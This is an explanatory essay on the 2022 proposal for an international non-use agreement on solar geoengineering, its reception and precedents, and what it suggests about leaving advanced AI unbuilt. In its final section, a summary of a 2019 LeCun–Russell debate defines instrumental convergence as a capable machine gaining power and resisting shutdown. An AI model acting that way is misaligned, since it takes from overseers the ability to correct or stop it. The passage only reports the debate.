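# The 2022 solar geoengineering non-use agreement as a template for AI non-development

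## What did the 2022 proposal ask governments to do, and why?

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Proposed methods include spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and brightening clouds over the sea. Nobody has yet cooled the planet with any of them. In January 2022, a group of climate and governance scholars asked governments to make a non-use agreement, a joint promise not to develop or deploy the technology.

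The 2022 climate proposal is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because some people want governments to agree not to build AI above a certain level of capability, either temporarily or permanently. Governments have seldom given up a technology that somebody wanted and nobody had yet built, so a detailed plan for doing so is a useful comparison.

### How aerosol injection would work

The most discussed method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would carry sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, where the gas turns into tiny droplets of sulfuric acid that scatter sunlight. Big volcanic eruptions do this naturally. Mount Pinatubo put roughly 10 to 15 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991 and cooled the planet by 0.3 to 0.5°C at the peak, according to *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from the Royal Society,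 Britain's national academy of sciences. The droplets don't stay up for long, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Climate models suggest that holding the planet 1°C cooler would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide every year, roughly the amount Pinatubo released.

Solar geoengineering would be inexpensive by the standards of climate policy. Recent estimates put the cost at a few tens of billions of dollars a year per degree of cooling, including development. These figures are rough, but several governments could afford it on their own.

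Lowering the average temperature would not restore the old climate, though. Rainfall and temperature would respond differently from place to place, and models can't reliably predict which regions would be worse off. Injecting aerosols only near the equator, or in only one hemisphere, could shift tropical rainfall a great deal. The carbon dioxide would also stay in the air and keep acidifying the oceans.

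A large programme would also be hard to stop safely. If the injections ended abruptly and nobody resumed them, at least half of the warming they had masked would return within ten years, faster than many ecosystems could adapt. A pause of a few months would probably do little harm, but whoever starts a large programme may commit their successors to continuing it for decades or even centuries.

### The open letter and its five commitments

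The proposal appeared on 17 January 2022 as a journal article and a two-page open letter. The article, *Solar geoengineering* by Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, set out the full case in *WIREs Climate Change*. Most of its sixteen authors were scholars of environmental politics and law. Frank Biermann of Utrecht University led the effort. The letter, *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, started with the support of 63 senior scholars, according to the University of Sydney's *Experts call for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering* (2022). Early signatories included the climate scientists Stefan Rahmstorf and Raymond Pierrehumbert, the science-studies scholar Sheila Jasanoff and the novelist Amitav Ghosh. Hulme, the journal's editor-in-chief, who had edited the article, also joined and announced it the same day in *International Non-Use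 Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*. By August 2026 the campaign, also called the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, had the support of more than 640 scholars.

Why then? In March 2021 a committee of the US National Academies had recommended a national research programme, and a Harvard group had planned a balloon test over Sweden before local opposition halted it. Biermann and his co-authors saw normalization at work, the process by which research and discussion make a technology look like an ordinary policy option. They wanted governments to interrupt it early. Each government that joined would commit itself to:

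1. **Public funding:** prohibit its national funding agencies from supporting the development of solar geoengineering technologies, at home or through international institutions.
2. **Outdoor experiments:** ban outdoor experiments with these technologies in areas under its jurisdiction.
3. **Patents:** grant no patent rights for them, including for supporting technologies such as refitting aircraft to inject aerosols.
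4. **Deployment:** not deploy such technologies if third parties develop them.
5. **International institutions:** object to making planetary solar geoengineering an established policy option in relevant international bodies, including in assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science for governments.

Biermann and colleagues say that the agreement would not prohibit atmospheric or climate research as such, but that it would ban projects that aim to develop solar geoengineering technology. The University of Sydney, where one of the sixteen authors works, told its readers that the proposal was a ban on research.

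*Calling for a Solar Geoengineering Non-use Agreement* (VanDeveer 2022) announced the campaign to an academic mailing list. Within hours, the climate economist Gernot Wagner replied with the first challenge to the proposal's limits on research. He noted that Ted Parson and David Keith had proposed a moratorium in 2013 that covered deployment but expressly allowed research, and asked whether scientists could still fly a research plane into the plume of the Tonga volcano to study its chemistry. VanDeveer, one of the sixteen people behind the proposal, answered that the group had deliberately not proposed exact treaty text, and that careful wording could separate such a flight from a large project designed to advance solar geoengineering.

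Computer modelling is harder to classify than the study of volcanoes, and most of what scientists know about aerosol injection comes from models. Two years later, several of the same researchers returned to the question with a group of lawyers. In *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering*, Gupta, Biermann and colleagues (2024) wrote that modelling could continue, depending on how strict governments chose to be.

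Biermann and colleagues expect little trouble from dual use, meaning research or equipment that serves both a permitted and a restricted purpose. They would look at the aims scientists state in research proposals and funding requests, and at projects that need a public licence. This works best when people are open about their work, as academics applying for grants mostly are.

The 2022 proposal also left some major issues to negotiation. Governments could make the ban permanent or adopt a temporary moratorium, and they could exempt local methods that pose little risk across borders, such as making surfaces in one area more reflective. The proposal contains no system of inspections or penalties. Gupta and colleagues later reviewed the options, from a shared register of research and patents to on-site inspections like those under the chemical weapons treaty.

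### Why the authors think nobody could govern it

Biermann and colleagues oppose researching solar geoengineering now and leaving the world to decide later whether to use it, because they see no fair way to make that decision.

Someone would have to decide how much to cool the planet, where to inject the aerosols, for how long, and who pays when a country blames a failed harvest on the programme. The question of who pays would be especially hard to settle, because a government facing drought might never be able to show what caused it. The Royal Society expects that it could take decades to detect an effect on surface temperatures with confidence, and changes in rainfall are even harder to detect.

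Solar geoengineering would affect every country differently, so Biermann and colleagues argue that every country, especially the poorest, should have real control over its use. By the figures they cite, almost 700 million people live on less than $1.90 a day, and these people have the least to fall back on if rainfall patterns change. They also suffer first from unchecked warming, which is why some researchers think rich countries owe them research into solar geoengineering. Biermann and colleagues answer that justice for the poor includes a say in the decision. They argue that vulnerable countries would need a collective veto, not just consultation, because others would own the technology.

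Would the owners hand over that control? The authors find little evidence for it, and they don't see a UN body that could make them:

- The General Assembly gives each country a vote, but its decisions don't bind anyone.
- The UN Environment Programme has a narrow mandate. In 2019 the United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked a resolution there that merely proposed an assessment of geoengineering.
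- The UN climate convention has no power to guarantee fair control over deployment.
- The Security Council can enforce decisions, but never against its five permanent members, and the authors think it lacks the legitimacy to set the world's temperature.

The 2022 proposal argues that voluntary codes of conduct are also inadequate, because experts from a few rich countries would dominate them and make the technology seem more respectable. It argues that fair deployment would require new international organizations, under democratic control and with enforcement powers that no existing body has.

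Gupta and colleagues checked part of this argument by reviewing the voting systems that international bodies use. They found that some favour rich or powerful states and none gives extra weight to vulnerable ones. They concluded that no system for running solar geoengineering would be acceptable to the United States, the European Union and most developing countries at once. For a ban, however, they think one country, one vote would be enough, as it is in the treaties on landmines and chemical weapons. Much of the case for a ban is that governments can agree to leave the technology alone without agreeing on a temperature. But a ban still has to restrain powerful states, and weak international institutions make that difficult too.

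### Why not wait?

Biermann and colleagues give two reasons for governments to address solar geoengineering now, even though nobody can deploy it yet.

One reason for the proposal is what economists call the free-driver effect. Cutting emissions has a free-rider problem because each country would like the others to pay, but aerosols create the opposite problem. Weitzman (2015) argues in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* that they are so cheap that a single state that felt itself in peril could act alone. The country that wants the most cooling could then set the temperature for all the others. Other countries might try to counteract the cooling, which is also worrying. Biermann and colleagues add that international law on the subject is vague, though Ruddigkeit, Bruggink and Gupta (2025) think the usual claim of legal gaps needs qualifying.

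The other reason is mitigation deterrence, also known as moral hazard, which is the risk that hope of a technical fix will weaken efforts to cut emissions. Biermann (2022) wrote in *The Case for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* that research would "simply delay and derail global climate policy". The evidence for this is indirect. He and his co-authors point to the energy industry's long record of delaying climate policy, partly by promising technical alternatives, and infer that it would use solar geoengineering in the same way. They don't show that any government has weakened its efforts to cut emissions because of solar geoengineering.

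These two worries explain why the five commitments are so broad. A free driver needs working equipment, so bans on testing and deployment would do much to stop one. But mitigation deterrence can happen if people merely believe the equipment is coming, so anyone who takes it seriously has reason to oppose research funding and IPCC endorsement too, and won't settle for the kind of moratorium on deployment that Parson and Keith had in mind.

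### How an agreement without everyone is supposed to work

The agreement would bind only the countries that signed it. What good is it, then, if the United States stays out?

Biermann and colleagues think a broad coalition could still deprive the technology of support. Funding agencies, foundations and companies would see that much of the world considers it unacceptable, and serious research groups would have less reason to enter the field. Foundations and universities could also make their own pledges, which would close a gap, because the five commitments do not directly ban private funding.

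According to the 2022 proposal, a coalition of the European Union, the African Union and a few other developing countries would come close to majorities in international institutions and could probably keep solar geoengineering out of formal climate agreements. Gupta and colleagues estimate that developing countries hold about 130 of roughly 190 votes under the usual UN rules. They argue that even a non-binding General Assembly resolution could discourage investors, and that a state acting alone against a declared majority would find it politically harder to keep funding a large programme.

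None of these measures would physically stop a determined government. The plan relies on acting early, while the technology still needs years of grants and test flights, and would do much less against a technology that was ready to use. Its effectiveness therefore depends on how much development aerosol injection still needs, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether existing aircraft could carry it out.

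Nor does the process have to begin with a treaty conference. VanDeveer, Biermann and colleagues, in *Three Pathways to Nonuse Agreement(s) on Solar Geoengineering*, describe three other ways in:

- **Civil society.** Campaign groups, universities and research funders adopt restrictions themselves and bring governments along. The model is the campaign against landmines, which six organizations founded and which led to the treaty of 1997. The United States never joined, yet its own landmine policy became more restrictive over time.
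- **Regions.** Neighbouring states agree on a ban for their part of the world. Twelve African countries did so with the Bamako Convention, which prohibits imports of hazardous waste into Africa and now has 27 parties.
- **A club of like-minded states.** A few governments make an agreement among themselves and invite others to join. Five countries began the Schengen area of open borders in this way, and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty grew out of talks among eighteen.

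The comparison with Schengen is a bit generous. Countries joined Schengen to get open borders, which outsiders didn't get, whereas a country outside a non-use club would benefit from the absence of solar geoengineering as much as the members.

### Had governments ever done this before?

Biermann and colleagues call their proposal "far from unprecedented" and list many international bans. They correctly note that some of these covered existing technologies and others covered future ones. Gupta and colleagues similarly distinguish reactive bans, which respond to known harm, from proactive bans, which try to prevent harm that nobody has yet experienced. Most treaties do some of both. For a ban on a technology that nobody has built, the main question about each precedent is how much of the banned technology already existed when governments acted.

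| Restriction | What it covers | What existed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons treaty (1972) | Development, production, stockpiling | Several states had run weapons programmes |
| Treaty on environmental modification (1977) | Military or other hostile use only | Armed forces had tried to change the weather |
| Ozone treaty (1987) | Phase-out of listed chemicals | Industry used them widely |
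| Antarctic environmental protocol (1991) | Mining in Antarctica | Mining was routine elsewhere, but had not begun there |
| Chemical weapons treaty (1993) | Development, production, possession, use | Armies had used and stockpiled them |
| US federal funding bans (since the 1990s) | Public money for human cloning research | Nobody had cloned a human being |
| Ocean fertilization resolution (2008) | Adding nutrients such as iron to the sea so that plankton take up more carbon dioxide | Scientists had run small trials at sea |

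The weapons treaties are the strongest in law, and they forbid new weapons as well as old ones, but governments already knew what poison gas did when they agreed to them. The 2022 proposal cites these treaties mainly to argue that banning one use need not stifle a whole science, since chemistry and medicine carried on without difficulty after the treaties of 1972 and 1993. The ozone treaty dealt with products already on sale. In Antarctica, governments did act before mining started, but they closed off a place rather than banning a method, and they may revisit the ban after fifty years.

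That leaves cloning and ocean fertilization as the cases where governments restrained a technology before anyone had a working form of it, and both restraints are modest. The American bans on public funding for cloning closely resemble the first of the five commitments, but they are one country's domestic policy and don't restrict private funding. The resolution on ocean fertilization is the closest precedent for the 2022 proposal because it is international and concerns another form of geoengineering. Governments adopted it by consensus, without legal force and with an exception for legitimate scientific research. A treaty amendment to put it into operation followed in 2013, but by early 2024 six states had ratified it, too few to bring it into force. Gupta and colleagues, who support a ban on solar geoengineering and looked for models, concluded that international law holds "no blueprint"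 for one, and that governments would have to assemble a new kind of agreement from parts of existing ones.

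## How was the proposal received, and has it held the technology back?

No group of governments has signed a non-use agreement like the one Biermann and colleagues proposed, though African environment ministers and the European Parliament have asked for one. Spending on solar geoengineering has grown since the proposal, and in 2025 one company raised about twice as much as the whole field received in 2024.

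Academics split over the proposal, mainly because of its possible effects on research. Duncan McLaren, a geoengineering scholar who signed the letter, explained his reasons in *Should There Be a ‘Non-Use’ Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?* (Legal Planet, early 2023). He noted that most academics on both sides agreed about deployment, and that all of them had condemned a company already selling "cooling credits".

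### The two camps

On 27 February 2023, more than 110 physical and biological scientists published a *Letter of support for research on atmospheric aerosols* (2023). They wanted responsible research into whether solar geoengineering could reduce climate risks and what new risks it would bring. They added that any decision to use it would first need separate work on law, ethics and politics. The non-use campaign published a rebuttal the same day. *Solar radiation management* (Jinnah and Dove, 2025), a history of the field's politics, counts the scientists' letter among several open letters for research that the 2022 proposal provoked.

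In 2024, the journal that had published the proposal carried a longer response, *Toward an evidence-informed, responsible, and inclusive debate on solar geoengineering* (Parson, Buck and colleagues, 2024). Parson, Buck, Jinnah and their two co-authors object to rejecting the technology before anyone has assessed it properly. They want separate rules for research and deployment. According to a summary by American University (2024), they would also "harness normalization", the process Biermann and colleagues want to stop, as a path to effective assessment and governance.

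The most recent defence of non-use is a Perspective in the journal *Earth System Governance*, described in the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a law professor there, led the work, and Aarti Gupta is among her co-authors. They blame the demand for more research on four misconceptions:

- that research can solve problems which are not really gaps in knowledge;
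- that the precautionary principle permits experiments, when it should restrain them;
- that people who advocate restrictions are trying to silence debate;
- that a role in governing research is a substitute for the power to decide.

### Judging the risks without experiments

Critics say a ban on outdoor experiments would stop scientists from gathering evidence that governments need, whether they reject the technology or use it.

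Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist and co-author of the Perspective, answers that no small test can show what solar geoengineering would do to the climate and ecosystems. Only full-scale deployment could, and by then people would be living with the results. He is probably right about rainfall and ecosystems, but small experiments can still answer narrower questions. Harvard's balloon project, SCoPEx, was meant to measure how aerosols behave in a plume. Such measurements can improve the models everybody relies on, including opponents who warn about shifting rainfall.

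The legal part of the reply is more ambitious. In *Precaution Means Non-Use*, published in July 2026, the campaign says that governments applying the precautionary principle should first assess the possible effects and their uncertainty, then weigh the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. If serious and unacceptable risks remain, they may prohibit an activity without full scientific proof of harm. The campaign also cites a recent advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters. Under that standard, developers would have to show that solar geoengineering is safe.

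Together with Cramer's point, this means developers can never succeed, because they must prove the technology safe before deploying it and only deployment could prove that. Supporters of non-use think this is the correct result. Critics can fairly reply that it rules out the technology whatever the experiments find, and that warming is dangerous too. The campaign refuses to trade one risk against the other because it sees the dangers of warming as a reason to cut emissions.

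Governments may not cut emissions fast enough. The UN climate conference in Antalya ended in November 2026 without agreement on its main decision, and the draft acknowledged that warming would probably pass 1.5°C within a few years. Gupta said the failure should make people even more wary of solar geoengineering. Joshua Elliott, chief scientist at the research funder Renaissance Philanthropy, told Heatmap News (*Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026) that the world had already passed every threshold at which the existing approach could work. His organization now brings together people who want to study alternatives.

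More data may not lead the two camps to agree. Davies (2026), in *Ideological divides around solar radiation modification geoengineering*, considers whether opponents mainly fear accidents, trust in rapid emissions cuts, or dislike the kind of society that solar geoengineering might create or allow to continue. Davies finds the last explanation most plausible.

### The people most exposed to warming

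Some African scientists worry that a ban would take an option away from the people who may need it most, or at least leave them ignorant of it. Kwesi Quagraine, a climate scientist in Ghana, said in SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts* that if the public came to believe the science was settled against the technology, African researchers would lose their case for funding while the debate continued in rich countries. Decisions affecting African rainfall would then be made without African expertise.

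Researchers in poorer countries are already at a disadvantage. Over 98 per cent of all funding goes to institutions in high-income countries, according to a 2025 issues note from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). However, one charity, the Degrees Initiative, has supported more than 170 researchers in 22 developing countries.

Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors reply that taking part in the research would not give vulnerable countries a say over whether anyone develops the technology. They can point to African governments, which have rejected it. But a government can reject solar geoengineering and still want its own scientists to understand it. Hosea Patrick, who studies African attitudes to the subject, told SRM360 that the ministers' stance was understandable but that research was still essential.

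### Secrecy and private money

A ban on public funding might also leave the work to companies and to people who prefer not to disclose it. This worry is reasonable, because the five commitments do not prohibit private funding.

There is one good example of opposition making scientists less open. In April 2024 a team mostly from the University of Washington sprayed sea salt from a decommissioned aircraft carrier in San Francisco Bay, to prepare for cloud-brightening research. The organizers kept quiet beforehand because they feared critics would try to stop them. The city council of Alameda, where the ship was docked, then voted to end the experiment, and the secrecy seems to have hurt the team's case.

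The evidence about companies is weaker. The start-up Stardust Solutions raised its money while public funding was also growing, so it is hard to argue that a shortage of public grants created it. When advocates of research expressed dismay at the funding deal, Bruggink, Low and colleagues asked in *Solar geoengineering for profit* why these advocates were surprised, since opponents had long argued that research opens the way to use.

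### Where research becomes development

The first commitment bars public funding for "the development of technologies", but the campaign's website lists this under the heading "No public funding". Parson reads it as a ban on funding research, and Heatmap News still described it that way in November 2026.

McLaren admitted people could too easily read the wording as a wider ban on research. He preferred a moratorium to a permanent ban, and suggested borrowing the research exception from the rules on ocean fertilization. He said that well-governed research might change his mind, and that he would keep asking the organizers which research they supported.

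The campaign has given only a partial answer. In July 2026 it repeated that atmospheric and climate science could continue, but it also warned against letting risky projects pass "under the guise of 'research'". The proposal doesn't specify who would decide which projects are allowed.

### What governments have said

By January 2026, academics in 65 countries had signed the letter, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Who opposes solar geoengineering*. More than 2,000 civil-society organizations have also endorsed it. Official support has come mainly from Africa and the Pacific, with some from Europe, according to the Agreement's *Statements of Public Agencies*.

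| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Mexico | Announced a ban on solar geoengineering experiments |
| August 2023 | African environment ministers | Called for a global mechanism for non-use |
| November 2023 | European Parliament | Asked the European Commission and member states to initiate a non-use agreement |
| February 2024 | UN Environment Assembly | Failed to agree on any resolution |
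| March 2024 | Vanuatu | Told the International Court of Justice that developing or using the technology conflicts with existing law |
| December 2024 | German Environment Agency | Rejected development and use, and recommended seeking a non-use agreement |
| July 2025 | African environment ministers | Called for the establishment of a non-use agreement |

Mexico's announcement is the only prohibition here. The others are requests, legal arguments and statements of position.

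The UN Environment Assembly had already failed to agree on solar geoengineering in 2019. In 2024 Switzerland and five other countries tried again. African countries, with support from Colombia, Fiji, Mexico, Pakistan and Vanuatu, wanted the assembly to recognize the call for non-use. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Japan opposed this, according to Yacob Mulugetta and his co-authors. The African Group then offered a much narrower text that would only have asked UNEP to report on options for a public repository of information. Delegates couldn't agree on that either, because they disagreed over whether to study benefits as well as risks. The sponsors withdrew the proposal before a vote, which suggests that a treaty is some way off.

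The campaign's biggest political success came in July 2025, when African ministers declared their "unequivocal rejection" of solar geoengineering and asked for a non-use agreement. But their position is narrower than the 2022 proposal. SRM360's *African Ministers Reject SRM* points out that they did not endorse prohibitions on research, funding or patents.

Parson called the statements perfunctory. He noted that this was one of 63 resolutions in the ministers' declaration, and that two campaign groups had celebrated the result almost two weeks before the text was final. In *Victory at AMCEN!* (2025), ETC Group openly described its own representative as "pushing hard" throughout the meeting. But lobbying doesn't make the position insincere. African governments had taken much the same line in 2023 and had defended it against the United States at the UN in 2024.

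### Bans with other motives

Mexico acted after Make Sunsets, a Silicon Valley start-up, carried out small releases there without consulting anyone. At the UN in 2024, Mexico deplored experiments done without the consent of states, Indigenous people or local communities. Jinnah and Dove infer that Mexico might accept some experiments if it had agreed to them first.

In 2024, American state legislators introduced more than a dozen bills to ban geoengineering. The bills were apparently inspired by the "chemtrail" conspiracy theory, which holds that aircraft are already spraying harmful substances for secret purposes. Tennessee passed one, which forbids releasing substances into the air to affect temperature, weather or sunlight. Similar bills appeared in 19 states between January and April 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has spoken in favour of such bans.

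As written, Tennessee's law does much of what the second commitment would require. But its supporters wanted to stop something that isn't happening, and they have little in common with scholars worried about fair global governance. A coalition of the two groups might not hold. Cynthia Scharf, a former UN climate official, fears that conservative populists could embrace solar geoengineering in a crisis.

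### What happened to the technology

Outdoor experiments have fared badly. Harvard's SCoPEx would have been the first to release aerosols into the stratosphere for solar geoengineering research. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Sámi people, helped stop the planned flight in Sweden in 2021, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024, citing problems with public engagement and several technical issues. In the early 2010s, amid disputes about a patent and governance, British researchers had dropped a much milder test that would have sprayed only water from a balloon.

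Money has moved the other way. Funding rose from about $35 million in 2010–2014 to more than $110 million in 2020–2024, by UNEP's figures, including $31 million in 2024 alone. Two newer commitments are large by comparison:

- **Britain.** The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder, runs a £56.8 million programme called Exploring Climate Cooling. It supports hardware and small field tests, and an editorial in The Guardian urged ministers to pull back. The programme also pays for studies of governance. Two of these found that strategic competition and sovereignty tended to drive negotiations more than climate concerns did, and that scientific experts often got overlooked, as ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports. That rather supports Biermann's argument about governance.
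- **Stardust.** In October 2025 this Israeli-American company raised $60 million from Lowercarbon Capital and other investors to develop reflective particles for the stratosphere. It was the largest venture investment the field had seen.

In May 2026 UNEP published a working paper whose subtitle stated that "scientific evidence does not support SRM as a viable climate solution". According to the summary of findings, which Renaud de Richter (2026) posted to a geoengineering mailing list, the methods are not ready for deployment and cannot replace emissions cuts. The summary also accepts research as a "limited scientific inquiry" under global oversight. The campaign welcomed the subtitle and criticized the rest. Janos Pasztor, who used to run an initiative on governing the technology, took roughly the opposite view, calling the subtitle misleading because the paper recommends much more research.

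By the autumn, solar geoengineering was attracting interest from people who had once avoided it. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) cites two former officials who say that American and European policymakers are privately considering the technology, and that some mainstream environmental groups now openly call for research. Private conversations are hard to check, but there is public interest too. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, has set up a working group to evaluate the risks and develop rules. In October, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate.

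### How much of this did the proposal cause?

Opponents halted the Swedish flight about ten months before the letter appeared, so the proposal didn't stop it. The wider opposition is older too. Parties to the UN biodiversity convention adopted a non-binding decision against geoengineering in 2010, and a coalition called Hands Off Mother Earth campaigned against the British balloon test soon afterwards. The later setbacks also have local explanations. In Mexico a start-up had acted uninvited, and in California a city council was taken by surprise.

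Funding is a better test of whether the proposal discouraged development. It grew, though it might have grown faster without the letter. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended spending $100–200 million on an American research programme alone, but the whole world spent only a little more than $100 million in the five years to 2024. Something kept the field small, but scientists had treated the subject as taboo long before 2022, and nobody has worked out how much difference the letter made.

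Its effect on language is easier to see. Bruggink, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Why oppose solar geoengineering?*, examined policy documents, civil-society declarations and academic statements, and found eight reasons for opposition:

- risks and uncertainties;
- failure to address the root causes of climate change;
- delay to emissions cuts;
- likely violations of international law;
- unjust power relations;
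- the difficulty of governing the technology;
- technological hubris;
- violation of the Earth's integrity.

Governments tended to stress law, precaution and emissions, while civil-society groups spoke more about colonial history and injustice. Despite these differences, the study found that opponents increasingly use the phrase "non-use".

Biermann and Gupta are two of the study's four authors, so they were assessing the spread of their own idea. But the documents support their assessment. African ministers, the European Parliament and the German agency all adopted the term "non-use" after January 2022. In its 2023 resolution, the Parliament objected that there was no "full global consensus on its acceptability", and the African Group used the same words at the UN three months later. Parson, who opposes the proposal, complains that it has "captured" the term, so that governments can no longer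 call for non-use without seeming to endorse restrictions on research.

A shared phrase helped governments with different worries make a common demand, but it hasn't yet led them to negotiate an agreement. In May 2026, two and a half years after the European Parliament asked for a non-use agreement, its research service published a briefing on governing research rather than on such an agreement, Erbach's *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (2026).

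## Does restraint on geoengineering show that advanced AI could be left unbuilt?

Restraint on geoengineering shows only in a weak sense that advanced AI could be left unbuilt. Solar geoengineering has looked cheap and valuable for years, yet nobody has cooled the planet with it, so useful technologies don't always get built. But hardly anyone stood to make money from it, while AI companies expect to make a great deal from AI, so geoengineering is a poor guide to how likely people are to leave advanced AI unbuilt.

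### Who made the comparison

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a September 2019 Facebook exchange in which the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell argued about instrumental convergence. This is the idea that almost any goal would give a capable machine reasons to gain power and resist shutdown. Russell compared such machines to fossil-fuel companies, which in his view had outwitted everyone else on climate change by single-mindedly pursuing profit. He told LeCun that he had just attended a National Academy of Sciences meeting where the consensus was that solar radiation management was too dangerous to develop. The reason was mitigation deterrence rather than physical danger, since fossil-fuel companies would use the technology's existence as leverage to keep burning carbon.

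Russell was making a point about corporations and didn't suggest that AI researchers copy this restraint. The consensus he described didn't become official advice either. In 2021 a National Academies committee recommended the research programme that alarmed Biermann and colleagues.

Geoengineering entered the debate about AI in 2022, when several writers took up technological restraint, meaning a decision to delay, limit or forgo a technology that someone had reason to pursue. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, August 2022) lists dozens of technologies that governments delayed or dropped, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. Its atmospheric example is Vietnam-era weather control, which treaties ended. It doesn't discuss solar geoengineering or the non-use proposal,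 which was then less than seven months old.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* for people who feared AI but dismissed slowing it down as hopeless. The essay (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies whose research or uptake, she guesses, concern about safety or ethics has drastically slowed. The list includes geoengineering, without explanation. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces against them are "feebler than commonly thought".

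Grace also argues that coordination seldom requires a global treaty. Even without an agreement between governments, researchers can decline to do the work, funders can refuse to pay for it, and stigma can discourage others. This fairly describes how geoengineering stayed small.

The AI debate has used geoengineering as evidence that restraint happens, but nobody appears to have proposed the non-use agreement itself as a model for AI. Two detailed plans for limiting AI, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), rely mainly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars draw on a wider range of institutions, including the IPCC, civil aviation and the physics laboratory CERN. Even Aguirre (2023), who wants AI left unbuilt, cites other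 precedents in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*: human cloning, changes to the human germ line, eugenics and advanced bioweapons.

### Who would have gained from cooling the planet?

The most detailed comparison is *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts. It belongs to a series on technologies that somebody could have profited from but gave up because of harms to others. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the series is meant to find out when concern about such harms can overcome large incentives, which would help predict how attitudes to dangerous AI might affect its development.

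Heninger looked only at stratospheric aerosol injection. He estimated its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, mostly from avoided climate damage. He then considered who might want to pay for it.

| Actor | What it stood to gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A global coalition | Most of the $1–10 trillion a year | Agreeing on something so controversial |
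| A large country | About $10 billion a year, net | Too little research to know the risks |
| A coastal city | Less than it would gain from levees | Levees cost the same or less |
| A large oil company | Marginal | Public backlash and lost markets |

These are excellent returns for the world as a whole. Even the least favourable estimates, $1 trillion of benefit for $10 billion of spending, give a return of a hundred to one. Heninger also allows for indirect costs of up to about $100 billion a year, from weaker solar power and possibly slower crop growth. Including these costs lowers the least favourable return to about nine to one.

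A country acting alone would receive little of this global benefit, because it would cool everyone else's territory along with its own and couldn't charge them for it. Heninger estimated the country's share from existing climate policy. Some large countries spend tens of billions of dollars a year on such policy and expect to gain tens of billions more from it. He estimated a net gain of roughly $10 billion a year, which is between a thousandth and a hundredth of the global benefit.

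That gain is small for a government that would be blamed for failed harvests abroad. It also depends on a low cost. If the cost matched the Royal Society's more recent estimate, in the tens of billions a year, a country that paid for everything could face a net loss. This somewhat weakens the free-driver effect, since a state that can afford aerosols still has little reason to use them unless it feels in real danger.

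The $10 billion may be too low, though. If benefits were proportional to economic size, a country with a tenth of the world economy would gain $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The figures differ partly because the trillions are a forecast for mid-century, while the $10 billion reflects what governments spend now. Governments may also undervalue climate damage.

Heninger's colleague Rick Korzekwa took up this problem twelve days later in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), which reviews the geoengineering study alongside studies of nuclear power and of vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He couldn't tell whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He calls this uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

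Another reason for doubt is that Heninger assumes the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of unchecked warming, which supporters of non-use dispute. If the supporters are right, governments rejected a technology that wasn't worth its risks, and the case is weaker evidence of whether they would reject one that was.

AI differs from geoengineering because a company with a better model can sell access to it and exclude anyone who doesn't pay. Korzekwa expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of geoengineering or nuclear power, and he mentioned that Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion in OpenAI. That is about as much as Heninger thought a large country would gain from a year of geoengineering.

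### How the research was held back

Heninger describes opposition at three stages: scientific papers, outdoor experiments and actual use. Stopping an earlier stage prevents the later ones.

Until 2006 scientists treated solar geoengineering as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, published an article on cooling the planet with aerosols. By 2009 the field was producing more than 50 papers a year.

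Outdoor experiments remained blocked. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, and they wrote the IPCC reports, which didn't recommend experiments. Government funders seemed to follow those reports and the advice of local climate scientists, so they rarely paid for research. When someone proposed a test, environmental groups organized against it, with Indigenous groups where possible, and lobbied advisory committees and governments.

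Heninger doubts that the two most common objections to solar geoengineering, mitigation deterrence and the lack of global governance, explain why governments never went further. He thinks mitigation deterrence is a weak explanation because climate policy is already far from what a rational government would do, and he doubts the governance explanation because large countries often pursue their own interests when international law is unclear. In his view, governments held back because they wouldn't try geoengineering without outdoor experiments to measure how well it worked and how risky it was. Korzekwa points out that the case against such experiments is circular: opponents object that nobody has shown experiments to be safe, and the evidence is missing because they have opposed even small ones.

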